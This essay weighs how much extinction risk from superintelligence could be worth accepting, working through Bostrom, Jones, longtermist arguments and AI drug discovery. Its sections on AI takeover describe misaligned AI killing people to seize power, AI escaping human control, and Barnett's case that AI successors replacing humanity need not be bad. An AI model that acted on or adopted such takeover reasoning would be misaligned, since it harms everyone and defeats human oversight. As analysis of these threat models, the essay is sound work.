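The argument for accepting some risk doesn't depend on accepting a risk near 97%. If the risk is 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a successful AI would have to add only 2.1 years to average remaining life to break even. At 10% it would have to add 4.4 years, and at the survey mean of 16.2%, 7.7 years. Medicine has achieved gains of this size before. An evaluator who cares only about the average lifespan of living people, and who must choose between building AI now and never building it, should therefore accept the risk at most published estimates unless AI would do very little for health.

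### Whether AI could stop ageing

About 0.05–0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07% permanently, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007). He calls this estimate conservative because superintelligence could also reduce accidents, infections and suicides.

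Cures for particular diseases would add only a few years to the average life. In adults, death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so even a treatment that halved the death rate at every age would give a 68-year-old the present risk of a 60-year-old and add only about eight years to the average life. A cure for cancer, which causes between a fifth and a quarter of deaths in rich countries, would add about three years, because the people it saved would soon face heart disease, dementia and other illnesses of old age. Bostrom's formula gives a risk cutoff of 17% for eight extra years and 7% for three.

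The same fact weakens Jones's result. Halving mortality adds 100 years in his model because he assumes that death rates do not rise with age. His cutoffs of 25% to 30% therefore apply to an AI that doubles remaining life, which for real people would require much more than halving their death rates. His assumption of 100 years of remaining life without AI errs in the other direction. If he had used Bostrom's 40 years, doubling them would have given a cutoff of about 40% for γ = 2.

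The highest cutoffs therefore depend on slowing or reversing ageing itself, and nobody has shown that any treatment can do this in people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 46 new drugs in 2026 by October 9, according to its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). All are for particular diseases or for medical procedures such as brain scans and anesthesia.

Doubt about whether ageing is curable lowers the cutoff surprisingly little. Suppose a successful superintelligence has only a 10% chance of stopping ageing, and people otherwise live their ordinary 40 more years. Average remaining life is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and the cutoff is still 77%, because the small chance of an enormous lifespan contributes most of the average. An evaluator who gives years in later centuries less weight than years in the next few decades would get a much lower figure.

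### What AI has done for medicine so far

By October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) still listed none on November 18. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. In a late-stage trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for an existing drug of the same type (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). AI's share of the credit is disputable because the company that discovered zasocitinib combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

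Rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease that mostly affects older people, can more plausibly be called an AI discovery. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, registered a final-stage trial in July 2026, but the trial had not begun recruiting at that point (IntuitionLabs, 2026).

The first phase of drug trials mainly tests safety, and the second looks for signs that the drug works. A 2024 analysis by the consultancy BCG, which IntuitionLabs cites, found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase but only about 40% passed the second, which is close to the industry's historical average. AI may so far have been better at designing safe molecules than at working out which biological process to target, and treating ageing is a problem of working out what to target. There have been prominent failures too. An AI-designed drug first entered human trials in January 2020,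 and its developers had abandoned it by 2022. In August 2025 the software company Schrödinger stopped work on a drug after it killed two patients. None of these drugs targets ageing itself.

This record of approvals gives little support to confident predictions of much longer lives, but it is also poor evidence against them. Drugs now reaching the end of trials come from AI systems far weaker than those of 2026, and a superintelligence would be much more capable still. Doubts that it could solve ageing would need to rest on biology, such as damage that no treatment can repair.

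### How soon treatments could reach people

Even a perfect drug would take time to test. The three phases of clinical trials together last two to seven years, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Approval can be quick when a drug is clearly valuable. In August 2026 the FDA approved Rasonque, a drug for advanced pancreatic cancer, 40 days after its developer applied, according to BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026). Drug Discovery News' *FDA approves first RAS-targeting drug for pancreatic cancer* describes a trial of 500 patients in which the drug more than doubled median survival. The FDA is also trying out studies that report their data to it in real time, according to Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026). These changes reduce the time spent on paperwork, but researchers still have to wait to see how patients fare.

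The wait could be short for a treatment that worked very well. About 5% of 80-year-olds die each year. If a drug halved that rate, then in a trial with 1,500 of them on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, about 38 people on the drug would die in the first year, compared with about 75 on the placebo. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. Finding out whether a 30-year-old could safely take the drug for decades would take much longer, and making enough of it for eight billion people might too.

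Bostrom treats these delays inconsistently. He argues that AI systems just short of superintelligence are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to spread around the world. But in his build-or-never model, mortality drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old on the day superintelligence is launched. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, perhaps by simulating the human body accurately enough to replace some of them, but he doesn't argue for this.

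How much a delay matters depends on whether people discount the future. The table uses Bostrom's death rates, assumes mortality stays at its present level until treatments arrive, and shows the cutoff for launching now instead of never. Bostrom's middle discount rate is 3%.

| Delay before treatments arrive | No discounting | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 69% | 44% |
| 10 years | 96% | 61% | 31% |
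| 20 years | 95% | 53% | 21% |

Without discounting, delay hardly matters, because the centuries gained by people who live to receive the treatment outweigh the losses of those who die before it arrives. A 3% discount rate alone more than halves the cutoff, and a 20-year delay halves it again. The bottom right-hand figure is only a little above the survey mean for AI risk. Much of the gap between Jones's 25% and Bostrom's 97% comes from discounting and the size of the medical gain they assume, and none from different attitudes to income.

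These averages also don't show that the age group with the most to gain depends on how soon treatments arrive. Older people have the most to gain from superintelligence if treatments arrive within a few years. If treatments take 20 years, most of today's 80-year-olds would face the risk of the launch but never receive the treatments.

### Longer life without superintelligence

Bostrom's 40 years is an estimate of how long people will live if medicine stays as it is, but medicine is improving anyway. In 2026 the FDA approved new treatments for high cholesterol, high blood pressure and obesity, which are major causes of heart disease. AI systems well short of superintelligence could speed up this work without anyone giving them control of anything important.

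The smaller the gain from superintelligence, the more this matters. Suppose superintelligence would bring average remaining life to 60 years, and ordinary medicine would reach 50 without it. The cutoff falls from 33% to 1 − 50/60, or 17%. In the 1,400-year case, an extra decade from ordinary medicine lowers the cutoff by less than one percentage point. What would matter there is a chance that ordinary research stops ageing too. If that chance were 20%, average remaining life without superintelligence would be 0.2 × 1,400 + 0.8 × 40, or 312 years, and the cutoff would fall from 97% to 78%. At 50% it would be 49%. (These sums ignore the fact that ordinary research would probably take longer.)

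Bostrom recognizes that an effective anti-ageing treatment would make it reasonable to wait much longer for superintelligence. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away, but he doesn't estimate its probability, and his main calculations leave it out, which favors launching. People who believe a superintelligence could cure ageing within a few years because the problem is simple enough should also accept some chance that human researchers with good AI tools could cure it within several decades. Today's children could expect to live that long, but slower research would be of little help to people already in their seventies.

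### Whether misaligned AI would kill everyone

Bostrom's p is the probability of extinction, which may be lower than the probability that people lose control of AI. He suggests that, on his assumptions, the tolerable chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100%, because it is far from certain that such a system would kill everyone.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of all living people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He thinks AI systems with no reason to keep people alive would kill them as a side effect of industrial expansion, for example by boiling the oceans. But sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually use, so a very slight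 preference for human survival could be enough. He puts the chance of such a preference at about 85%. Many people could still die in the takeover itself, since killing them might make it easier to seize or keep power.

Greenblatt calls the notes speculative and low-effort, and most of the argument depends on the 85% figure. One reader replied that the chance of AI caring even a little about people was no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the usual result of a takeover. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* is closer to Greenblatt's view, estimating a chance of around 50% that a takeover involves billions of deaths. Nobody has observed a takeover, so these estimates rest on reasoning about what goals such systems would have.

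If Greenblatt is right, the cutoff for the risk of a takeover is higher than the cutoff for the risk of extinction. Suppose a takeover kills half the population and the survivors live out their normal 40 years, for an average of 20 years per person. If success would bring 60 years, launching is better than never launching as long as the chance of a takeover is below (60 − 40)/(60 − 20), or 50%. The cutoff would be 33% if a takeover always meant extinction. But Greenblatt acknowledges that survival could also be worse than death. If the survivors' lives were as bad as present lives are good, the average value of a takeover would be −20 years, and the cutoff would drop to (60 − 40)/(60 + 20), or 25%.

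## The case for patience on behalf of future generations

Bostrom's 97% cutoff counts only people alive today. In the earlier *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumes instead that everyone who might ever live counts equally, and concludes that safety matters enormously more than the speed of technological progress.

His starting point seems to favor speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilization could support 10^10 people around each star, it would have 10^23 people at any one time. Each second of delay in settling those stars would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds can run on computers, the estimate rises to 10^29 lives per second.

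Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a small fraction of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose a civilization could flourish for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about as much on average. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By existential risk he means the risk of extinction or of anything else that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential.

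By the same arithmetic, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Someone who counts only people alive today would want a reduction closer to a whole percentage point, because just under 1% of them die each year. Neither standard requires risk aversion. Bostrom's utilitarian maximizes the expected number of good lives, and is patient because so many of those lives lie in the future.

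### What the ten million years assume

Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, and that a happy life is equally valuable no matter how many other happy people exist or when it is lived. He thinks weaker versions of these assumptions would be enough, including ones that discount the future somewhat.

The argument depends more on its premise about discounting than he suggests. If an evaluator cares 1% less about welfare for each year it lies in the future, a year's delay loses 1% of the total, and one percentage point of safety justifies a delay of up to one year instead of ten million. At a discount rate of 0.01%, it justifies up to a century. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make a similar argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* and concede that it fails with even a modest discount rate of this kind. They add that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting welfare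 merely because it comes later. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed with the philosophers.

The argument doesn't depend on space settlement, however. In the most conservative scenario Greaves and MacAskill consider, humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, with 10^14 lives still to come. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of 10,000 years, far longer than any pause people have proposed.

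A further assumption is that surviving the present danger leads to a long future. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* disputes this. Preventing extinction soon might mostly raise the chance of futures only slightly better than extinction, such as humanity dying out a little later, without making the astronomically good ones much more likely. This objection is powerful against a measure that gets humanity through one plague and leaves it exposed to the next, but weaker against safer superintelligence, which could remove many of the later dangers.

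Those other dangers make waiting riskier. If they carried a 0.01% yearly chance of extinction, reducing the risk of extinction from AI by one percentage point would justify only a century of delay. For this reason, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole.

### Building later and never building

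Bostrom compares a future with the same future starting ten million years later. The comparison works only if people can still build AI, or find another way to reach the stars, after the delay. A permanent ban on AI might limit humanity to a small fraction of its potential, which would make the ban an existential catastrophe by his definition.

The chance that a pause becomes permanent therefore counts against it, even for someone with unlimited patience. Suppose that launching AI now carries a 20% risk of extinction, that a pause has a 5% chance of never ending, and that without AI nearly all of the future's value is lost. The pause is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below 15.8%, since 0.95 × 0.842 is 0.80, the chance of avoiding extinction by launching now. This threshold is nearly the same whether the pause is meant to last five years or fifty.

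If the only alternative to building now is never building, the same utilitarian should accept almost any risk. Suppose, for illustration, that successful AI leads to a future of 10^16 lives, and that without AI there would be 10^12. The highest extinction risk worth accepting is then 1 − 10^12/10^16, or 99.99%. Someone who would wait ten million years to remove one percentage point of risk would also take a 99.9% chance of extinction rather than give up AI forever. The two choices are consistent because both maximize the expected number of lives.

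The 99.99% cutoff depends on the large future being out of reach without AI. If humanity had a 50% chance of getting there by slower means, the cutoff would fall to 50%, and with a 90% chance it would fall to 10%. When one possible future is ten thousand times larger than the other, this utilitarian should choose whichever option is more likely to lead to the larger one.

Risk aversion over the number of lives changes the result as well. Suppose the value of a future with n lives is

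V(n) = n / (n + 10^11).

This value has a ceiling of 1 and reaches half of it at 10^11 lives, which is roughly the number of people born so far. The future without AI is now worth 0.909 and the future with AI is worth 0.99999, so the cutoff is only about 9%. Moving the halfway point changes it again:

| Number of lives at which value reaches half its ceiling | Cutoff risk |
|---|---|
| 10^10 | 1% |
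| 10^11 | 9% |
| 10^12 | 50% |
| 10^13 | 91% |
| No ceiling | 99.99% |

As with income, a ceiling leads to caution only if the status quo is already close to it. But everyday choices don't show how much the trillionth future life adds to the value of the first hundred billion, so where to put the halfway point is largely a matter of moral judgment.

The same ceiling makes an evaluator more patient. If the 10^16 lives are spread evenly over a billion years and there is no ceiling, removing one percentage point of risk is worth losing about 1% of them, which corresponds to Bostrom's figure of a ten-million-year delay. With a ceiling whose halfway point is 10^11 lives, it is worth losing about 99.9% of them, because the remaining 10^13 lives still provide 99% of the maximum value. Risk aversion over the number of lives therefore favors both waiting and a permanent ban, whereas simply counting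 future people favors waiting but opposes a permanent ban.

### Jones's results with little discounting

Jones also counts future generations, but in his main calculations the planner discounts them at an effective 2% a year (impatience plus the death rate minus the birth rate). He then lowered this rate to 0.55% to see what a planner with more concern for the distant future would accept. These are Jones's cutoffs for an AI that brings infinite income at once, with and without a halving of the death rate:

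| γ | 2% rate, income only | 2% rate, income and half the mortality | 0.55% rate, income only | 0.55% rate, income and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

If AI does not improve health, the cutoff falls as the planner becomes more patient, and it reaches zero when the effective discount rate does. In this economic version of Bostrom's argument for patience, infinite income only brings people to the ceiling on utility sooner than ordinary growth would, while extinction would eliminate an almost endless future near that ceiling.

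When AI halves mortality, greater patience has the opposite effect, and even a planner with γ = 3 should accept a risk of up to 91%. Lower mortality cuts the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which raises the value of the future from 182 times that of a single year to 2,000 times (1/0.0005). The cutoff is therefore 1 − 182/2,000, or 91%, and income barely affects it.

Most of that elevenfold gain comes from extra people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever. For example, with impatience of 1% and a birth rate of 1.45%, the population would grow by 0.45% a year without AI and by 0.95% with it. After 500 years, the population would be about 9 times today's size without AI and about 116 times with it.

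Suppose instead that people responded to longer lives by having fewer children, so that the population grew no faster than before. Jones's planner would then see no benefit in longer lives, because the planner adds up years of life across everyone and is indifferent between one person living 200 years and two people each living 100. The cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 would return to 3.1% and 0.9%.

Jones anticipates part of this concern. He describes a world with no discounting where the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed time. Doubling lifespans would permanently double the population, and a utilitarian should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for this. So the acceptable risk can be high even if the population doesn't grow forever. But the example assumes that births stay the same. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, doubling lifespans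 would mean halving births, and the acceptable risk would be zero.

The 91% figure is also sensitive to the exact rate Jones chose, which he set so that lower mortality would bring the effective discount rate close to zero. If impatience and births had cancelled out, halving mortality would have lowered the rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the cutoff from longer life alone would have been 50%. These calculations support a high tolerance for risk on behalf of future generations only if longer lives mean more people. Someone who cares only about people alive today can value longer lives without that assumption.

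### Whether risk aversion strengthens the longtermist case

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions today is their effect on the far future. They estimate that the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24 and that the chance of an AI catastrophe within a century is at least 0.1%. If a billion dollars of careful spending reduced that chance by a hundredth of its value, every $100 would do as much good as saving a trillion lives, while $100 spent on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives.

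These figures are expected values, so they don't account for risk aversion. Mild risk aversion over total welfare slightly strengthens the case for AI safety, but strong risk aversion can weaken it. Greaves and MacAskill write that risk aversion "seems to strengthen the case", because spending on AI safety makes a catastrophe less likely. But with V(n) and its halfway point at 10^11 lives, the advantage of AI safety over malaria nets on their numbers falls from 40 trillion times to about 4,000 times, which is still large. It falls because the nets save lives even if humanity soon dies out, and each life then adds far more to the total value because there are so few.

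Their claim fits decisions about AI development better than decisions about charity. A ceiling on the value of future lives cut the build-or-never cutoff from 99.99% to 9% and made waiting more attractive. Both results assume that extinction is the worst possible outcome, but Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that it may not be. Efforts to prevent extinction make both a long happy future and a long miserable one more likely.

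Risk aversion can reverse the longtermist conclusion, as an invented example shows. Suppose that if humanity survives, its future has a 70% chance of being worth +100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The average value of survival is +40, so survival looks better. A risk-averse evaluator might instead start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement of 200, weighted by the square of its probability. That gives −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, which makes extinction slightly better. In a later version of the paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew observes that many readers will take such a result as proof that one of the premises is wrong, but he remains agnostic.

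His argument gives less support to a risky AI launch than it might seem to, because AI could cause a long, miserable future as well as extinction. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader who uses superintelligence to take over the world and then hands power to an immortal AI that shares his ideology. An evaluator who fears centuries of misery more than extinction has a strong reason to delay AI until people can prevent such an outcome, but little reason to delay it just to lower the risk of extinction.

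### Whether AI successors would carry on what matters

Longtermists often list AI alongside asteroids and pandemics as a threat to the whole future. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects that an asteroid could leave the world without any civilization, whereas AI systems that killed or displaced humanity could build their own. If those systems were conscious or had preferences that mattered morally, a utilitarian should count their welfare like anyone else's. Barnett compares this replacement to ordinary generational turnover, in which everyone alive also dies and others take their place.

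Barnett agrees that the deaths of eight billion people would be a disaster, but he thinks we should weigh them against the deaths that AI could prevent if it were not delayed. He thinks people who consider human extinction caused by AI astronomically worse are relying on a special attachment to the human species, which utilitarians are not supposed to have. He accepts that utilitarians could argue for delay on other grounds, such as that AI successors would feel nothing or would suffer terribly. But he complains that advocates of delay seldom make that argument or offer evidence for it.

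Greaves and MacAskill accept much of his premise but draw a different conclusion. Like him, they expect a huge population after an AI takeover, perhaps made up almost entirely of AIs with moral status. How well those beings live would depend heavily on the goals of the AI in charge, so people who care about the far future have good reason to influence those goals before it is too late. This holds even for many people who see no loss if future generations never exist, because a large population would exist either way.

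Barnett's objection depends on s, the value of a future under AI successors as a share of the value of a future that humans guide. Preventing a takeover saves 1 − s of the human-guided future's value, so reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth (1 − s) × 10 million years of delay. That is a million years if s is 0.9 and 10,000 years if s is 0.999. For a strict utilitarian, the objection succeeds only if s is extremely close to 1, and if s is above 1, the utilitarian should welcome the takeover.

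Barnett replies to critics that AI civilization could turn out to be much more or much less valuable than human civilization, and that we should suspend judgment until there is better evidence. That is a reasonable description of what we know, but it doesn't settle what a utilitarian should do, because with stakes this large, an estimate of s that leans even slightly either way decides the matter. The utilitarian case for patience therefore depends on a guess about the inner lives of machines that nobody has built yet.

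There are decent reasons to guess that s is below 1. Critics point out that future humans would inherit our genes and culture and so share much of what we value, whereas AI systems might not. Barnett replies that real AI systems will learn from human writing, so their values would not be arbitrary. His reply is fair for AI systems in general but less convincing for those that would take over. A system willing to kill eight billion people would have shown that it cares little about the welfare of others, and it would then decide how its own workers and copies live. AI successors might also lack consciousness. And humans with well-behaved AI could also create a future full of happy digital minds, so that future doesn't require a takeover.

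Other critics accept that they value humanity for its own sake and see nothing wrong with that. One argues that people living now have inherited obligations to the next generation and have no right to trade away that generation's influence. Barnett's argument describes such views accurately but does not refute them.

Barnett doubts that most people care so much about the species. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys a century of utopia and then dies peacefully, and sentient aliens inherit the Earth. In the other, everyone alive suffers two brutal years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He suspects that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but this shows only that they wouldn't accept universal misery to preserve humanity. Delaying AI would harm people much less than that, so they could choose utopia in his example and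 still favor delay.

### Counting some future people, or counting them for less

Many people would reject both the view that the unborn don't matter and the view that they outweigh the living by trillions to one. A modest step away from counting only the living is to include children who will be born whatever happens. Bostrom included them in his person-affecting view in 2003 but not in 2026.

Whether to count children born before the launch matters when the launch is years away. Suppose the choice is between launching AI in 10 years at a 10% risk and launching it in 20 years at a lower one. About 1.3 billion children will be born in the next 10 years under either plan, and nearly all of them would survive the decade after that. Assume that 7.5 billion of the people alive today would live to see the earlier launch and 6.9 billion the later one, and that the main benefit comes from being alive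 when a launch succeeds. The extra decade is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk to 2.2% when only people alive today count, or to 3.4% when the children count too.

Including these children therefore makes an evaluator slightly more patient, but still far less patient than Bostrom's utilitarian, who would wait the extra decade to cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. It also does not protect people who would be born only if the launch goes well. They fall outside the group, and they include nearly everyone in the future.

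Later generations can also count through the concerns of people alive today. Bostrom considers an elderly person who would benefit from an early launch but prefers a later one for the sake of a grandchild. He notes that young people also have parents and grandparents who might not live to see a later launch, and suggests that these concerns might roughly cancel out. That is plausible for relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out people's hopes for grandchildren who don't exist yet and for humanity after their own deaths. Extinction would defeat those hopes, and concern for people who have already died doesn't offset them, since an early launch can't help the dead.

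An evaluator could also give all later generations a limited weight as a group. Let F be how many times worse it would be to lose them than for everyone alive to lose their remaining 40 years. Assume that later generations would be just as numerous and live just as well without AI. If a successful AI gives the living L years on average, the cutoff is

p* = (L − 40) / (L + 40F).

| Weight on later generations (F) | AI brings 80 years | AI brings 1,400 years |
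|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97% |
| 1 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 8% | 76% |
| 100 | 1% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% |

If AI only doubles people's remaining years of life, even a modest concern for later generations is enough to make most of the extinction risks that experts think likely unacceptable. If AI increases those remaining years to 1,400, someone could consider the loss of all future generations ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive and still accept a 76% risk of extinction.

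Weighting the future by its number of people makes F much higher. With 10^14 future lives of ordinary length, the low estimate in which humanity never leaves Earth, F is above 20,000 and the cutoff is below 0.2% even for a 1,400-year life. An evaluator who gave each future life only a hundredth of the weight of a present one would still have an F of about 220 and a cutoff of 13%. They would accept a much higher risk only if they gave future people almost no weight, capped those people's total weight, or believed that AI would improve those people's own prospects. A successful AI would improve those prospects if it protected humanity from a war or plague that might otherwise prevent later generations from existing.

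## The case that faster development protects against other catastrophes

Whether that protection is a reason to build AI sooner depends on how the danger arises. In 2014, Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk. State risk lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. For example, nuclear arsenals could lead to a war in any year that countries keep them, so the total risk grows with time. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, such as switching on an AI whose goals nobody has checked. Waiting adds to state risk but not to transition risk, which it may reduce if people use the time to prepare.

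Slowing AI can raise the risk of catastrophe even when AI is the only danger, if people learn nothing in the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. In the model, an AI already in use might escape human control in any month, and each more capable AI adds a new danger when it arrives. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One proposed rule would cut the share of computing power used to make AI more capable from 50% to 7.7%, which would stretch the period to 30 months. If safety research achieved nothing, the extra months would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under ten other sets of assumptions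 about safety research, rules of this kind lowered the chance by between 15 and 71 points.

### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. They start with a hazard rate, δ(A), that depends only on the level of technology, A. Cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazard rate over all future years, and the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is e^(−X). The same sum can run over levels of technology instead of years:

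X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology passes through level A. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level and so halves the risk. Suppose a dangerous stage lasts 200 years and carries a 0.1% risk each year, after which humanity is safe. X is then 0.2, and the chance of survival is 82%. If technology advanced twice as fast, the stage would last 100 years and the chance of survival would be 90%.

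Faster development may raise the yearly risk for a while, because more dangerous technologies arrive sooner. In this model, that temporary increase doesn't affect long-term survival, since humanity would have to pass through the same levels of technology anyway. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to the technology of 1924. Each year might be safer than a year today, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again.

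Stopping forever is the worst choice in the model, because even a small yearly risk eventually makes catastrophe certain if it never falls. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business writer's commentary on a later version of the paper, uses this to argue against pausing technology. But at a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 690 years, and a ten-year pause would lower the chance of survival by one percentage point. Such a pause is still worthwhile if it reduces the risk from the next technology by more than that.

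The benefit of speed also requires technology to eventually become almost perfectly safe. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster development can only change when it happens. An earlier catastrophe would matter greatly to people alive now, though not to someone who cares only whether humanity survives forever.

### Why richer societies buy more safety

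Nothing in that argument gives a reason to expect technology to become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning risky production methods. Technology makes it possible to consume an amount A, and the planner allows people to consume a share x of it. The hazard rate becomes

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

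The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger, α measures how much danger new technology adds, and β measures how well sacrifices reduce it. In their simulation, α = 1 and β = 2, so the hazard rate doubles if technology doubles and nobody responds. Halving the share that people consume cuts the rate to a quarter. A society that did both would keep its consumption the same and halve its hazard rate. Better technology can lower the hazard rate without reducing consumption only if β is greater than α. Otherwise, no policy can save humanity without driving consumption towards zero.

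While society is poor, the planner spends nothing on safety, because extra consumption is valuable and the future is not yet worth much. The hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts spending on safety, and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have described a similar one for pollution.

Whether the fall is fast enough depends on γ, the curvature over income. On the best path, once safety spending has begun,

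C^(1−γ) = β × δ × V,

where C is consumption and V is the expected value of humanity's whole future. The left side is the utility lost by cutting consumption by a small fraction, and the right side is the benefit of the extra safety. With γ = 2, the left side halves every time consumption doubles. V stops growing because utility has a ceiling, so the planner keeps buying safety until the hazard rate has halved too. With γ below 1, a 1% cut in consumption costs more utility as people get richer, and V grows just as fast. The hazard rate then settles at a constant level and eventually destroys humanity. At γ = 1 it does fall, but too slowly. With the simulation's other values, each tenfold increase in humanity's age would leave only about one chance in ten of having survived it.

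Putting those values into Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas, with technology growing 2% a year, gives these long-run results:

| γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Yearly growth of consumption | Can humanity survive indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | 1% | No |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/time | 1% | No |
| 1.5 | Shrinks by 0.4% each year | 0.8% | Yes |
| 2 | Shrinks by 0.7% each year | 0.7% | Yes |
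| 3 | Shrinks by 1% each year | 0.5% | Yes |

In Jones's models, a γ above 1 leads the planner to turn down a risky AI because extra income adds so little to welfare. In this model, a γ above 1 instead makes growth protective, because people who have little use for more consumption spend their new wealth on safety. The results are compatible because Jones's planner can only accept or refuse a fixed risk, while this planner can pay to reduce it. But with γ = 3, three-quarters of all growth goes to safety, and after a century the share of their potential consumption that people actually consume has fallen by 78%.

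### What a ten-year leap would do

The simulation uses γ = 1.5 and a present hazard rate of about 0.1% a year. The hazard rate rises to nearly 0.2% over about 25 years, then declines over several centuries. In this simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology jumped ahead ten years today, humanity would skip a cumulative risk of about 1.1%, and its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

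The gain is small because more than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk comes after the peak, during the long decline. It is also small compared with most estimates of the risk from AI. An AI that moved all technology forward by ten years would improve humanity's long-term chances only if its own extinction risk were below 1.1%. It would have to move technology forward by about 35 years to justify a 5% risk, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and by well over a century to justify the survey's mean of 16.2%. A superintelligence could conceivably advance technology that far, but safety policies would have to advance with it, and it is much less conceivable that they would advance as far.

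For people alive today, the leap would make catastrophe slightly more likely, because it replaces ten fairly safe years of their lifetimes with ten riskier ones at the end. In the simulation, the risk over the next 40 years rises by about 0.4 percentage points, from roughly 6%. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. Considered alone, state risk would reverse the usual positions, in which people who count only the living want AI sooner because of ageing and people who count future generations are willing to wait.

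### Speeding up only some technologies

A leap forward in the simulation moves everything that affects risk by the same ten years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can happen when it doesn't. Suppose that technology adds danger, while policies and protective tools improve on a timetable of their own, so that the hazard rate is

δ = A / (1 + t)².

If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows faster, in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and humanity is certain to die out.

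Advanced AI looks more like this example than a balanced leap. It could speed up research on both weapons and medicines, but governments would still need time to negotiate treaties, pass laws and learn which dangers to take seriously. Uneven progress can also be an advantage if people choose what to speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well protect people from pandemics better than changing the overall speed of research. An evaluator could accept their whole argument about state risk and still want to delay general-purpose AI while speeding up narrower systems that help with defense.

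### Whether governments would buy the safety

The planner in the model responds optimally to danger, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that poor policy could cancel or reverse the benefits of growth. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that governments spend far too little on reducing existential risk, even if they discount the future at ordinary rates. They also quote philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, around a millionth of world output. The full cost is probably much larger, since the estimate leaves out regulation and measures that also prevent smaller disasters.

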